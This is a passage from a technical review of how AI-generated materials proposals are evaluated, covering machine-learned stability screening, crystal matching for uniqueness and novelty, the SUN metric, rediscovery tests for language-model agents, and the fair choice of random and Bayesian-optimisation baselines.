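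Even the best MLIPs can greatly overcount stable crystals when few of the candidates are stable. eSEN-30M-OAM correctly passes 92.3% of stable structures and wrongly passes 1.3% of unstable ones. If a language model proposes 10,000 crystals, of which 100 are stable, and the same error rates hold, the MLIP passes about 92 stable crystals and 129 unstable ones. The total of 221 is more than twice the true number. If only 10 are stable, it passes about 139. This range is realistic, since many generators in Betala and colleagues' benchmark have stable shares of 1% or less. The error rates may differ for generated crystals, since those far above the hull are easy to reject and those with strange chemistry may not be.

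The remedy is to run DFT on the candidates the MLIP passes, which in this example takes 221 calculations instead of 10,000. The problem is smaller for a search that tests only its most promising candidates. About 97% of the 10,000 materials that eqV2 S DeNS ranked as most stable were in fact stable, compared with 77% of all the materials it predicted to be stable.

Riebesell and colleagues count a material as stable if it lies on or below the hull of the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystals, even when another material in the test set lies lower. If they updated the hull after every find, a later find could make an earlier one unstable. For example, a search might propose an AB3 at −0.27, which is 0.02 below the hull, and several rounds later find AB2 at −0.45, which leaves that AB3 0.07 above the hull. A fixed hull avoids these reversals but counts more successes than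 the final hull would support.

### Stability against small movements

Energy above the hull measures thermodynamic stability, which is about whether some other material or mixture has less energy. Dynamic stability is about whether the crystal returns to its shape after a small disturbance. The atoms in a crystal vibrate in collective patterns called phonons. If the atoms move a small distance u along one such pattern, the energy changes by about ½ku², and the frequency of the vibration is

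ω = √(k/m),

where m is the mass that moves. When k is positive, the energy rises and the atoms swing back. When k is negative, the energy falls, the square root is imaginary, and the crystal slides into a different structure. The starting structure was a saddle point, like a ball balanced on a mountain pass.

Relaxation can miss this, because a calculation that starts from a symmetric structure in a small unit cell may never push the atoms in the unstable direction. Betala and colleagues warn that structures within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull may be saddle points, so their "metastable" label doesn't guarantee that a crystal would persist. A saddle point can even lie below the known hull. The composition is then still promising, because the atoms can shift into a structure with even lower energy, but the proposed structure is wrong.

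Calculating phonons with DFT usually takes too much computation for large searches, and Riebesell and colleagues left dynamic stability out of their test for lack of data. MLIPs are now fast enough to make these calculations practical, but a model that ranks stability well can still get vibrations wrong. A test of predicted heat conduction, which depends on phonons, makes up 40% of Matbench Discovery's current overall score. eqV2 M and eSEN-30M-OAM have similar F1 scores for stability, at 0.917 and 0.925, but their errors on the heat conduction test are 1.771 and 0.17. An evaluator who used eqV2 M to look for saddle points would therefore have little reason to trust the result.

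### Whether anyone could make it

Stability estimates usually describe a perfect crystal at absolute zero, but chemists make materials at high temperatures, from particular starting powders, and the reaction may stop at a different product. Large atoms of similar size may also mix at random over the crystal's sites, and the small unit cells in DFT databases can't represent this disorder.

Schlesinger and colleagues tested how far thermodynamics can help. Alongside energy above the hull, they used a measure of how selective a recipe is:

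Γ = 0.16 ΔG + 0.56 C1 + 0.28 C2.

ΔG is the energy change when the starting materials form the target, C1 is the advantage of the strongest competing product over the target, and C2 measures how readily the finished target reacts with leftover starting materials. Lower values are better. The team calculated Γ for 2,495 published oxide recipes, and 92% had values below 0.1 eV per atom. In 41% of cases, the chemists had used the starting materials that score best on the formula.

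Γ can distinguish between materials that lie about the same distance above the hull. LaNb3O9 and LaGaO3 are both about 0.03 eV per atom above it, but their recipes have Γ values of 0.102 and 0.040, respectively. When lanthanum oxide and niobium oxide react, LaNbO4 forms much more readily than LaNb3O9. Chemists have still made LaNb3O9, so a value slightly above 0.1 doesn't rule a material out.

The team then generated 2,673 hypothetical oxides with Chemeleon, a program that turns formulas into structures. Only 40% were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, and only 16% met both limits. Both shares are probably too high. The team compared energies from CHGNet, a 2023 MLIP, with a hull built from DFT data, which Betala and colleagues advise against. On a sample of 100, CHGNet's energies were 0.025 to 0.035 eV per atom too low on average. The team had also chosen the chemical systems with the most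 candidates near the hull.

Next they ran four machine-learning models that predict whether a material can be made. Three of them predicted that 50% to 77% of the oxides could be made, including 39% to 66% of the 679 oxides more than 0.2 above the hull, where a successful synthesis would be exceptional. The fourth, SynthNN, predicted this for 14% of the oxides and almost none of the least stable. Schlesinger and colleagues conclude that such models probably add little to thermodynamic calculations at present. Their test can't settle this, because nobody tried to make the oxides. It measures whether the models agree with thermodynamics, so a model that had correctly learned something beyond thermodynamics would score lower for it.

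The thermodynamic limits come from successful syntheses. Sun and colleagues' survey shows that most materials chemists have made lie close to the hull, but not that most materials close to the hull can be made, which is what someone choosing a candidate needs to know. The best direct evidence so far comes from Szymanski and colleagues' robot laboratory, which made 63% of its targets. All its targets were on or very near the hull, so there is no success rate for compounds far above it to compare this with. The 63% also depends on the recipes the laboratory used, and writing a recipe that works is a separate task for a language model.

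## Deciding whether a proposed material is new

Neither the validity filter nor the hull shows whether a proposal repeats a known material or another proposal, so evaluations add two more counts. Uniqueness is the share of proposals that remain after the evaluator removes repeats within the batch. Novelty is the share that match nothing in a reference set of known materials. If G is the batch and T the reference set, then

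uniqueness = |distinct(G)| / |G| and novelty = |{x in G : x not in T}| / |G|.

An agent that runs for many rounds can submit the same material twice, so its proposals need the same checks. Both formulas rely on a rule for deciding whether two crystals are the same. The rule has to be flexible, because two files can describe one crystal using different origins, different cell edges or a unit cell eight times larger.

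### How a program matches two crystals

Most evaluations leave the comparison to StructureMatcher, a tool in the open-source Python library pymatgen. Negishi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling*, examined how it works and where it fails. With the default settings, the program does the following:

1. It compares the compositions. If the proportions of the elements differ, it returns "different" without looking at the atoms' positions.
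2. It reduces each crystal to its smallest repeating cell and scales the two cells to the same volume.
3. It looks for ways to lay one cell over the other so that the edge lengths agree within 20% and the angles within 5 degrees.
4. For each of these, it slides one crystal over the other, pairs up atoms of the same element and finds the largest distance between partners.
5. It returns "same" if, in the best alignment, that distance is below 0.3 times the typical spacing of the atoms, which is the cube root of the volume per atom.

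The tolerances are loose, partly because two calculations of one crystal rarely give exactly the same cell. In caesium chloride, the typical spacing is 3.27 Å, so an atom can be almost 1 Å out of place and still match. If a model writes 0.4 for each chlorine coordinate instead of 0.5, the atom is 0.71 Å off and the file still matches the real crystal. If it writes 0.1, the chlorine is 2.9 Å off. Even when the alignment splits that error between the two atoms, each is 1.4 Å from its partner, so the program classifies the structures as different. This is the faulty file that passed Betala and colleagues' distance test, and it now counts as a new material that only the energy calculation would remove.

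A yes-or-no answer also changes abruptly as an atom moves. Suppose a file describes caesium chloride with a doubled cell of four atoms. The program reduces it to the usual two atoms and finds the match. But if one atom has moved so far that the program no longer recognises the repetition, it keeps all four atoms and finds no match.

The number of unique crystals can also depend on the order in which the program checks them. Crystal A can match B, and B can match C, while A and C are too far apart to match. The program counts a proposal as unique if it matches no earlier one, so the order A, B, C gives one unique crystal and the order A, C, B gives two. Negishi and colleagues shuffled 10,000 crystals from CDVAE, Xie and colleagues' 2021 generator, five times. Uniqueness varied only between 99.40% and 99.47%, so the order matters little in practice.

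The composition check in step 1 has a much larger effect. For all seven generators that Negishi and colleagues tested, uniqueness by formula alone was within 12 percentage points of uniqueness by the full comparison, so most crystals counted as unique because no other proposal had the same formula. A program that put thousands of element combinations into one well-known structure would score close to 100%. It therefore helps to split the novelty figure, as Betala and colleagues do, into crystals with a new formula, those with a known formula but a new symmetry, and those that differ only in geometry.

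### What the reference set leaves out

Measured novelty also depends on the size of the reference set. When Betala and colleagues replaced MP-20 with LeMat-Bulk, which has about 5 million crystals, the novelty of the diffusion model MatterGen fell from 83.1% to 70.5%. MatterGen was trained on MP-20, so the first figure shows how much it copies its training data. The LeMat-Bulk figure is more relevant to discovering new materials. Outsiders rarely have the full training data of a general language model, so they can usually measure only its novelty against a reference set like LeMat-Bulk.

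A novelty check against the 5 million crystals in LeMat-Bulk still labels some known materials as new. AFLOW is a database of computed crystals that didn't feed into LeMat-Bulk, and 21.5% of its crystals were labeled novel. So were 3.7% of the already synthesized materials that Betala and colleagues also scored for stability. All of these labels are wrong, either because LeMat-Bulk lacks the material or because the matching method failed to recognize it.

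Disordered compounds, in which two elements share one set of positions at random, are a bigger gap because DFT databases list ordered arrangements instead. If a model proposes an ordered version of a known disordered compound, the matcher finds no equivalent in the reference set.

This gap was central to a dispute over A-Lab, the robot laboratory of Szymanski and colleagues. Their paper, first published as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. The team had picked targets that the Materials Project marked "theoretical", meaning that the main database of known inorganic crystals did not list them.

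Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went back to the X-ray diffraction patterns, which serve as fingerprints of a powder's crystal structure, and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They found these problems in the 36 compounds with the strongest claims, and some compounds had several:

- In 24, the prediction put different metals in separate positions, but the pattern gave no evidence of this order, and a disordered version was already known.
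- In 18, the predicted structure fitted the pattern very poorly.
- In 8, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted.
- In 3, the identification was right but chemists had already reported the compound.

One of the 24 was Sn2Sb2Pb4O13, which was predicted to have tin and antimony in fixed places. Chemists had reported the same formula in the 1980s, but with the two metals mixed. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions give nearly identical patterns and the experiment couldn't tell them apart. Mg3NiO4 is a clearer case, because the predicted ordering of magnesium and nickel would produce an extra peak that the measured pattern lacks. The edge of its cell, 4.203 Å, is also about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide (4.214 Å) to nickel oxide (4.172 Å), as expected for a random mixture in which one metal atom in four is nickel.

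In the 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues conceded that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and they removed "novel" from the paper's title. They maintained that most of the syntheses had worked. After manually re-analysing the patterns, they counted 36 compounds as made and four as unclear. Leeman and colleagues had reconstructed the patterns from published images and did not call their fits definitive, so some identifications remain open. Szymanski and colleagues also counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes, so A-Lab's 63% success rate is not the rate at which the predicted structures formed.

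Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, set a stricter rule. They counted a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They melted together the elements of 34 three-element compounds that databases place on or near the hull. Three met the rule: GdPt2Ge, TiPt5Si and ZrPt5Si. Ten others formed a disordered relative of the prediction. The team later found four of the 34 compositions in older papers. One of them, YSnCu, was already in the main database of known crystals, although the Materials Project labelled it theoretical. The 34 came from databases, not a language model, and the team used only one synthesis method, so 3 in 34 doesn't estimate how often a language model's proposals would succeed.

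Another group had trained a model to predict, from the formula alone, how likely two elements are to share a position. Among the compounds from the same experiment, it gave a likelihood of at least 0.5 to nine of the ten that came out disordered, and at most 0.2 to all six that formed a predicted structure. An evaluator could also flag proposals with a high likelihood and search the literature for a disordered version before calling them new.

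### The SUN rate

Most work on generators reports stability, uniqueness and novelty as a single number, the SUN rate:

SUN = |novel(unique(stable(G)))| / |G|.

To calculate the SUN rate, the evaluator keeps the stable proposals, removes repeats and known materials, and divides the number left by the number of submissions. In Betala and colleagues' benchmark, 159 of the 2,500 structures from PLaID++, the language model trained with stability scores, were stable. Of those, 109 were distinct, and 22 of the distinct ones were new, so the SUN rate is 0.9%. The mSUN rate is the equivalent for metastable structures. Betala and colleagues exclude stable structures from it, while other groups include them.

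| Source of the 2,500 structures | Novel | SUN | mSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 70.5% | 0.1% | 15.8% |
| PLaID++ | 24.2% | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| DiffCSP, a diffusion model | 66.2% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Random elements in known structure types | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.1% |
| Known compounds with some elements swapped | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Materials that somebody has made | 3.7% | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The last row should be zero, since none of those materials is new. Its 0.2% comes from four structures, and only two of the twelve generators in the benchmark had more. A difference of a few structures in the strict SUN rate is therefore almost no evidence that one generator is better than another. The row of random elements, a useful baseline for mSUN, came close to MatterGen, but only after an MLIP had filtered out structures that looked too unstable.

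SUN rates from different papers are rarely comparable. DiffCSP scored 4.1% against MP-20 and 0.0% against LeMat-Bulk. In *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model*, Zhou, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report 31.2% for their generator, which they call the highest SUN rate to date. They calculated it over 10,000 structures that had already passed a test for negative formation energy. That filter may have removed few structures, since all 50,000 in another of their runs passed it, but the result still can't be compared directly with a rate calculated over all submissions.

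### Why the rate falls with more draws

The SUN rate also depends on how many structures the evaluator draws. Let p_i be the chance that a single draw gives crystal i, where i runs over all the stable and new crystals that the generator can produce. The chance that crystal i turns up at least once in N draws is 1 − (1 − p_i)^N, so the expected rate is

SUN(N) = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^N].

The number of distinct good crystals found, as a share of N draws, can only fall as N grows, and it falls faster for a generator that often repeats the same few crystals. Suppose one generator spreads 20% of its draws evenly over 400 good crystals, and another spreads 10% of its draws evenly over a million. With 2,000 draws, the first finds about 253 crystals (12.6%) and the second about 200 (10%). With 100,000 draws, the first has found all 400 of its crystals (0.4%), while the second has found about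 9,950 (just under 10%).

Nazarov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2026), in *DAMi*, measured this effect on real generators. They started from MiAD, a diffusion model, and trained it further with a reward for predicted stability and a penalty for drifting from the original model. They compared it with Chemeleon2-GRPO, another diffusion model trained with rewards.

| Generator | SUN at 2,000 draws | At 10,000 | At 100,000 |
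|---|---|---|---|
| MiAD, no reward training | 12.65% | 11.08% | 9.36% |
| Chemeleon2-GRPO | 19.05% | 15.05% | 7.70% |
| MiAD, reward training with a strong penalty | 17.15% | 15.55% | 10.32% |
| MiAD, reward training with a weak penalty | 21.50% | 11.47% | 3.19% |

The weak penalty gives the best result at 2,000 draws and the worst at 100,000. Chemeleon2-GRPO starts more than six points ahead of the untrained MiAD but ends up behind it. At 10,000 draws it trails the strongly penalised MiAD by half a point, which is not much more than chance would produce. Nazarov and colleagues also chose their final models partly by the scores they report, which slightly favours those models. The differences at 100,000 draws are too large for chance or this selection to explain.

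One argument is that large samples matter most, because generating structures takes far fewer resources than checking them. For an agent that proposes 50 materials, small samples matter most, and a SUN (stable, unique and novel) rate from 100,000 draws is a poor guide to how it will do. A fair comparison of two systems needs the same number of draws from each, and that number should be close to what the user will generate.

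### A continuous version

Negishi and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no answers with graded ones. Each proposal x gets three scores between 0 and 1, and

cSUN(x) = cS(x)^a · cU(x)^b · cN(x)^c,

where a, b and c let the user weight stability, uniqueness or novelty more heavily. The uniqueness score cU is the average distance from x to all the other proposals. The novelty score cN is the distance to the nearest crystal in the training data. The stability score cS is 1 on or below the hull and drops in a straight line to 0 at 0.43 eV per atom. Crystals at 0.09 and 0.11 above the hull score 0.79 and 0.74, whereas a cut-off at 0.1 would give them 1 and 0.

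The distance between two crystals has two parts. One measures how much the elements must change to turn one formula into the other, counting a swap between chemically similar elements as a small change. The other compares the two crystals' average distances from an atom to its nearest neighbour, its second nearest, and so on up to the hundredth. The table compares zinc oxide in its usual structure, wurtzite, with four other crystals.

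| Compared with | StructureMatcher | Continuous distance |
|---|---|---|
| The same crystal with a larger cell | 0 | 0.000 |
| Zinc oxide in the rock-salt structure | 1 | 0.114 |
| Gallium nitride in the wurtzite structure | 1 | 0.699 |
| Bismuth telluride, Bi2Te3 | 1 | 0.881 |

With continuous scores, moving an atom slightly changes the score only slightly, and reordering the batch doesn't change it. CDVAE ranked first on yes-or-no uniqueness but did poorly on continuous uniqueness, because its crystals are rarely identical but tend to be similar.

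cSUN is harder to interpret than SUN. A SUN rate of 10% means that one proposal in ten is stable, unique and novel, but a cSUN of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fraction of proposals. The generous limit on stability also affects the ranking. MatterGen and an earlier Chemeleon2 model scored below the MP-20 test set on ordinary SUN and above it on cSUN, probably because cSUN gives them credit for novel crystals between 0.1 and 0.43 eV per atom above the hull. The structural part of the distance has a weight of only about 0.22, so a completely new structure of a known compound can't score more than about 0.22 for novelty. Researchers looking for new forms of carbon would have to change the weights. A graded distance also doesn't help with disordered compounds that the reference set leaves out.

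### Rediscovery, the opposite test

Because nobody knows in advance which new proposals will work, some researchers withhold materials already known to exist and check whether the search finds them. This test can mislead if the language model read about those materials during training.

*From Phase Prediction to Phase Design* (Peivaste and Belouettar, 2026) reports such a test on high-entropy alloys, which mix four or more metals in large proportions. The agent had to find alloys whose atoms stack in a chosen pattern: face-centred cubic (FCC), body-centred cubic (BCC) or a mixture of the two. It ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken. The oracle was a classifier trained on published alloys that returns the probability of each pattern. A proposal counted as a rediscovery if the classifier gave the chosen pattern a probability above 0.8 and the proposal was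 close to a withheld alloy on 13 measures, such as average atomic radius, even if it contained different metals.

| Target | Best probability: agent | Bayesian optimisation | Random search | Rediscovery: agent | Bayesian optimisation | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 38% | 0.1% | 0% |
| BCC | 0.952 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 18% | 0% | 0% |
| BCC and FCC | 0.906 | 0.953 | 0.591 | 38% | 0% | 0% |

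These are averages over ten runs. The agent used about 5 to 10 classifier calls per run, compared with 20 for Bayesian optimisation and 50 for random search. By the classifier's scores, Bayesian optimisation matched or beat the agent on all three targets, and random search did so on two. Yet neither method found more than a tiny fraction of the withheld alloys. Random proposals were typically 2.4 to 22.8 times as far from the withheld alloys as the agent's. The agent's result for BCC is less reliable than its others, since two of the ten runs produced nearly all the hits.

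The experiment shows that a classifier's high score means little for alloys far from its training data. The classifier was 94.7% accurate on withheld alloys, but those came from the same literature as its training data. Its near-certain predictions about alloys unlike any that people have made are unchecked extrapolations. These distant alloys are not necessarily bad. Nobody has tried to make them, and their distance from known alloys would raise their score on a novelty test, though it lowers their score on the rediscovery test.

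Familiarity with known alloys probably explains much of the agent's advantage. When Peivaste and Belouettar removed the alloy statistics from the agent's prompt, leaving only the task and the tools, rediscovery rose to 43% for FCC, 69% for BCC and 61% for the mixture, over five runs per target. Without the statistics, about 85% of the agent's high-scoring FCC proposals belonged to the family of CoCrFeMnNi, the best-known high-entropy alloy. For the mixed target, only 39% of its compositions were distinct, compared with 100% for the agent with the full prompt.

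The full agent's familiarity with published alloys could still explain why it beat the other methods. Peivaste and Belouettar argue that it can't, because those methods searched the same metals and found nothing. But Bayesian optimisation and random search have no memory of published alloys, so they would be expected to score zero if memory were the advantage. The full prompt also supplied much of this knowledge. It gave the average share of each metal in known alloys of each type, and some runs began with a hint such as starting from nickel, cobalt, chromium and iron. The baselines received only a list of 12 to 15 permitted metals. Bayesian optimisation could also mix nearly all of them at once, which few real alloys do.

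There is some evidence that the agent was searching. For BCC alloys, the average probability rose from about 0.60 to 0.88 as the agent received feedback. For FCC alloys, it was above 0.97 on the first call, so feedback can explain little of that result. Comparing the agent with a program that samples small variations on the average compositions in the prompt, without a language model, would show how much the agent added. Without that baseline, the result supports the narrower claim that knowledge of published alloys keeps proposals close to them.

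## Measuring search speed against random and machine-learning baselines

The SUN rate describes a batch of proposals, but it doesn't show whether a search found good materials sooner than a simpler method would have. Neither does the hit rate on its own, which is the share of oracle queries that turn up a good candidate. An agent that finds 20 good materials in 50 queries barely beats chance if 35% of the candidates in its search space are good, because random choice would find 17 or 18 on average. An agent that finds only five in 50 queries beats chance tenfold if 1% of the candidates are good, because random choice would find an average of one in every two runs. In the simulated searches in *Machine-learned metrics for predicting the likelihood of success in materials discovery* (2019), the share of good candidates in the search space also had a strong effect on how hard the search was.

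### What random choice achieves

For a finite list, the performance of random choice has an exact formula. Suppose the list has N candidates, K of them hits, and the search goes through it in random order without repeats. The K hits split the N − K misses into K + 1 stretches: one before the first hit, one between each hit and the next, and one after the last. All orders are equally likely, so every stretch has the same average length, (N − K)/(K + 1). The first hit comes one draw after the first stretch ends, at an average position of

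1 + (N − K)/(K + 1) = (N + 1)/(K + 1).

If a list of N candidates contains K hits, random choice finds hit number j after j(N + 1)/(K + 1) draws on average. In a list of 1,000, it needs about 500 draws to find a single hit and 91 to find the first of ten. When Demir and colleagues ran random choice 1,000 times on their list of 921 alloys, it took 462 draws on average to reach the one with the best Kerr rotation (a magnetic effect on reflected light), close to the 461 given by the formula.

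The average hides a wide spread. With one hit in the list, every position is equally likely, and the standard deviation is about 0.29N, or 266 draws for the 921 alloys. With ten hits in 1,000, half of all random searches find one by draw 67. The chance of at least one hit in n draws is

P = 1 − C(N − K, n)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For n = 50 this comes to 40%. A single run in which a language model finds one of the ten hits within 50 queries is therefore weak evidence that it is better than chance.

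Many searches look for the highest value of a property and have no fixed list of hits. For these, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, a review of laboratories that choose and run their own experiments, give the typical best value y_n after n random draws:

F(y_n)^n = 1/2,

where F(y) is the share of the search space with a value of y or lower. After 50 draws, F is 0.986, so the best candidate in a typical run is already in the top 1.4% of the space. If the candidates there are nearly as good as the very best one, no method can beat random choice by much at 50 queries.

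### Curves and ratios

Most efficiency measures come from one of two curves. The best-so-far curve plots b_t, the highest score among the first t queries. The discovery curve plots D(t), the number of hits among those queries. In the table, y_max is the best score in the search space, t(k) is the number of queries a method needs to reach k hits, and B is the query budget.

| Measure | Formula | What the evaluator has to know |
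|---|---|---|
| Gap to the optimum | (y_max − b_t) / y_max | The best score in the space |
| Iterations to the optimum | Smallest t at which b_t = y_max | The best score in the space |
| Hit rate | D(t) / t | Nothing more |
| Coverage | D(t) / K | The number of hits in the space |
| Hit probability | Share of repeat runs with D(t) ≥ 1 | Results of many runs |
| Acceleration factor | AF(k) = t_baseline(k) / t_agent(k) | A baseline run |
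| Enhancement factor | EF(t) = D_agent(t) / D_baseline(t) | A baseline run |
| Area under the discovery curve | AUDC = (2/B²) ∫ D(t) dt, from 0 to B | Nothing more |

The factor 2/B² in the last row scales the score so that a search in which every query is a hit scores 1. An early hit adds more area than a late one, so a search gets a higher AUDC by finding more hits or finding them sooner.

Suppose a baseline and an agent each have a budget of 50 queries. The baseline makes its finds at queries 10, 25 and 45, and the agent makes its finds at queries 4, 9, 15 and 30.

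| Where the evaluator reads the curves | Agent | Baseline | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First find | Query 4 | Query 10 | AF(1) = 2.5 |
| Third find | Query 15 | Query 45 | AF(3) = 3 |
| Fourth find | Query 30 | Never | AF(4) undefined |
| After 20 queries | 3 finds | 1 find | EF(20) = 3 |
| After 25 queries | 3 finds | 2 finds | EF(25) = 1.5 |
| After 45 queries | 4 finds | 3 finds | EF(45) = 1.3 |
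| Whole run | AUDC 0.11 | AUDC 0.06 | About 2 |

Factors of 3 and 1.3 are both correct for this agent, depending on k and t, so people can quote whichever supports their view of it. Evaluators can prevent this by choosing k and t before the run or by publishing the whole curve.

AF is undefined when the baseline finds nothing, so Malik and colleagues set it to 50, their full query budget. This happened in a small number of their five-element systems, but a few such values can dominate the mean. If nine systems have an AF of 3 and a tenth is assigned 50, the mean is 7.7 and the median is still 3.

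Adesiji and colleagues collected published acceleration factors ranging from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Their table lists one project twice because its guided search for tough printed structures was 18 times faster than a grid search at reaching the grid's best result and 56 times faster at reaching the guided search's best result. The median also combines comparisons with different baselines, including grids, human experts and other algorithms. It is 5 among the 19 entries that compare a guided search with random choice.

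Enhancement factors rise early in a search, then decline as random choice catches up. In the reviewed studies, they peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension, where a dimension is one adjustable quantity, such as the share of an element. Once every candidate on the list has been tested, both methods have found everything and the enhancement factor is exactly 1.

Papers define these metrics differently. Adesiji and colleagues define EF as the best value found by the guided search divided by the best value found by random search, instead of comparing the number of hits. This ratio can't exceed the best value in the space divided by the median value, because random search typically reaches the median on its first draw. An EF of 1.2 may therefore be close to the maximum. *Quantifying the performance of machine learning models in materials discovery* (2022) puts the guided search's query count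 in the numerator of the acceleration ratio, so a search that needs a quarter of the baseline's queries scores 0.25 instead of 4.

The speedup over random choice also depends on the goal of the search. In *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020) simulated searches through 2,121 metal oxide catalysts that robots had already made and measured, and counted the best 21 as good. By the formula above, random choice finds its first good catalyst after about 96 draws but needs about 1,640 to find 17 of them. Two of the guided methods found about 17, or 80% of the good catalysts, in roughly 100 measurements, about 16 times faster. For finding any one good catalyst, the speedup stayed well below tenfold in the main comparison. The guided methods needed 10 to 40 measurements before their predictions were useful, and by then random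 choice already had a fair chance of success.

### Bayesian optimisation

The standard guided method is Bayesian optimisation, which usually works as follows:

1. Query one or a few starting candidates.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results. For every untested candidate x, this model gives a predicted score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x).
3. Use both numbers to calculate how much a query of x would be worth. The formula for this is the acquisition function.
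4. Query the candidate with the highest value, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

A Gaussian process assumes that similar candidates have similar scores. A function called the kernel sets how similar. A common one is

k(r) = exp(−r²/2l²),

where r is the distance between two candidates, measured on features such as their composition, and l is the length scale, the distance over which scores stay related. The kernel gives a correlation of 1 for identical candidates and close to 0 for very different ones.

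The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, the average amount by which a query would beat the best score so far, b, counting a worse result as zero:

EI(x) = (μ(x) − b) Φ(z) + σ(x) φ(z), with z = (μ(x) − b)/σ(x).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The first term favours candidates with high predicted scores and the second favours uncertain ones.

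A search with one result shows the balance between predicted score and uncertainty. In this example, scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and measurements have no noise. If the first candidate scored y, a candidate with correlation k to it has a predicted score of ky and an uncertainty of √(1 − k²). A close relative of the first candidate (k = 0.8) has a predicted score of 0.8y and an uncertainty of 0.6, while a distant one (k = 0.1) has a predicted score of 0.1y and an uncertainty of about 0.99.

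| First result | Candidate | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+1) | Close relative | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Good (+1) | Distant | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Bad (−1) | Close relative | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Bad (−1) | Distant | −0.1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The method stays near good results and moves away from bad ones. Both behaviours follow from the formula, so neither has to be programmed.

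How much faster Bayesian optimisation is than random choice depends on the property. Demir and colleagues tested it on the 921 alloys of iron, cobalt and nickel. It reached the best Kerr rotation in 8.4 queries on average, 55 times faster than random choice, but took 92 queries to reach the highest coercivity (resistance to losing magnetisation), only five times faster. An agent's strong result against Bayesian optimisation on one property is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on another.

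When a language model chooses candidates directly from a written history of results, the search has no explicit μ and σ. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a Gaussian process, which provides both. The agent can ask the Gaussian process for a suggestion, then accept, change or overrule it, and can also narrow the search region during the run. As with other agents that use tools, a fair test also runs the Gaussian process search without the language model.

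### Other rivals

An evolutionary search keeps its best candidates, makes new ones by altering one or combining two, and drops the worst. It needs no statistical model but usually needs many queries. Qin, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *What Are LLM Agents Actually Learning on Low-Budget Molecular Optimization Benchmarks?* that classical optimisers for molecules, including a genetic algorithm and a generator trained by reinforcement learning, typically take thousands of evaluations to reach high scores. An agent that beats one of them at 50 queries has therefore beaten it outside the conditions it was built for.

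Surrogate ranking fixes the order of queries before the first one. In Malik and colleagues' version, the generator Chemeleon produces 1,024 structures, a small MLIP ranks them by predicted stability, and the oracle evaluates candidates from the top of the ranking. This pipeline has no language model and does not learn from the oracle's results, yet its average AF relative to random structures was 6.4. Chemeleon without the ranking step had an AF of 1.7, a gain that comes from having learned what crystals look like. An agent that is five times faster than random structures could therefore be slower than surrogate ranking.

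Rohr and colleagues point out that researchers do not choose experiments at random. Human experts are a more realistic baseline, but few studies include them. Adesiji and colleagues describe one that compared Bayesian optimisation with 50 chemists at improving the yield of a reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had overtaken their average by the fifteenth, so the ranking depended on how many experiments were counted.

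### How a baseline ends up too weak

A poor choice of settings can ruin Bayesian optimisation without any visible error. *What Actually Matters for Materials Discovery* (Cinquin, Lo and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on eight tasks that involve choosing molecules from a list. It did hardly any better than random choice when the length scale started at 0.69, the default in a popular software package. Starting the length scale at √d, where d is the number of features that describe each molecule, greatly improved the results on all eight tasks.

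This happens because distances grow with the number of features. If each of 100 features has a standard deviation of 1, two unrelated molecules are typically about 14 apart. With l = 0.69, the kernel above gives a correlation of about 10^−91, so the model treats every molecule as unrelated to every other. All untested candidates then have the same predicted score and uncertainty, so the choice among them is arbitrary. With l = √100 = 10, the correlation is 0.37 and the model can learn from its results. The software adjusts the length scale as data come in, but Cinquin and colleagues found that the starting value still decided the outcome.

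Other poorly chosen settings have similarly hurt Bayesian optimisation. In *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design*, Tripp and Hernández-Lobato (2024) identified three problems: a wrong assumption about how widely scores vary, too much smoothing, and a poor search for the candidate that maximises the acquisition function. After they fixed these, a basic version of Bayesian optimisation had the highest overall score on a standard set of 23 molecule design tasks. Both studies used molecules, which have different features from crystals, so the best settings may not carry over. Still, they are good reason to distrust a comparison in which a language model beats Bayesian optimisation if the paper doesn't report the optimiser's settings.

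Tuning can also make a baseline unrealistically strong. Cinquin and colleagues note that choosing the best settings uses up experimental data, which a real project would have to pay for. An evaluator who tries 20 settings on a known data set and reports the best has used far more queries than the stated budget, as has one who rewrites a language model's prompt until it does well on the test data. A fair procedure chooses the settings and the prompt on separate tasks, or counts the tuning queries toward the budget.

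Baselines can also do worse than the agent because they have less information, as in Peivaste and Belouettar's alloy test, or because they search a harder space. In Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the random generator draws each cell edge between 3 and 15 Å regardless of how many atoms the cell holds, so many cells are far too dense or too empty. The paper presents this generator as a minimal baseline, and acceleration factors relative to it are higher than they would be against random structures of sensible density. Rohr and colleagues warn of a similar problem with grid searches, where needlessly fine steps can make exhaustive testing look arbitrarily slow.

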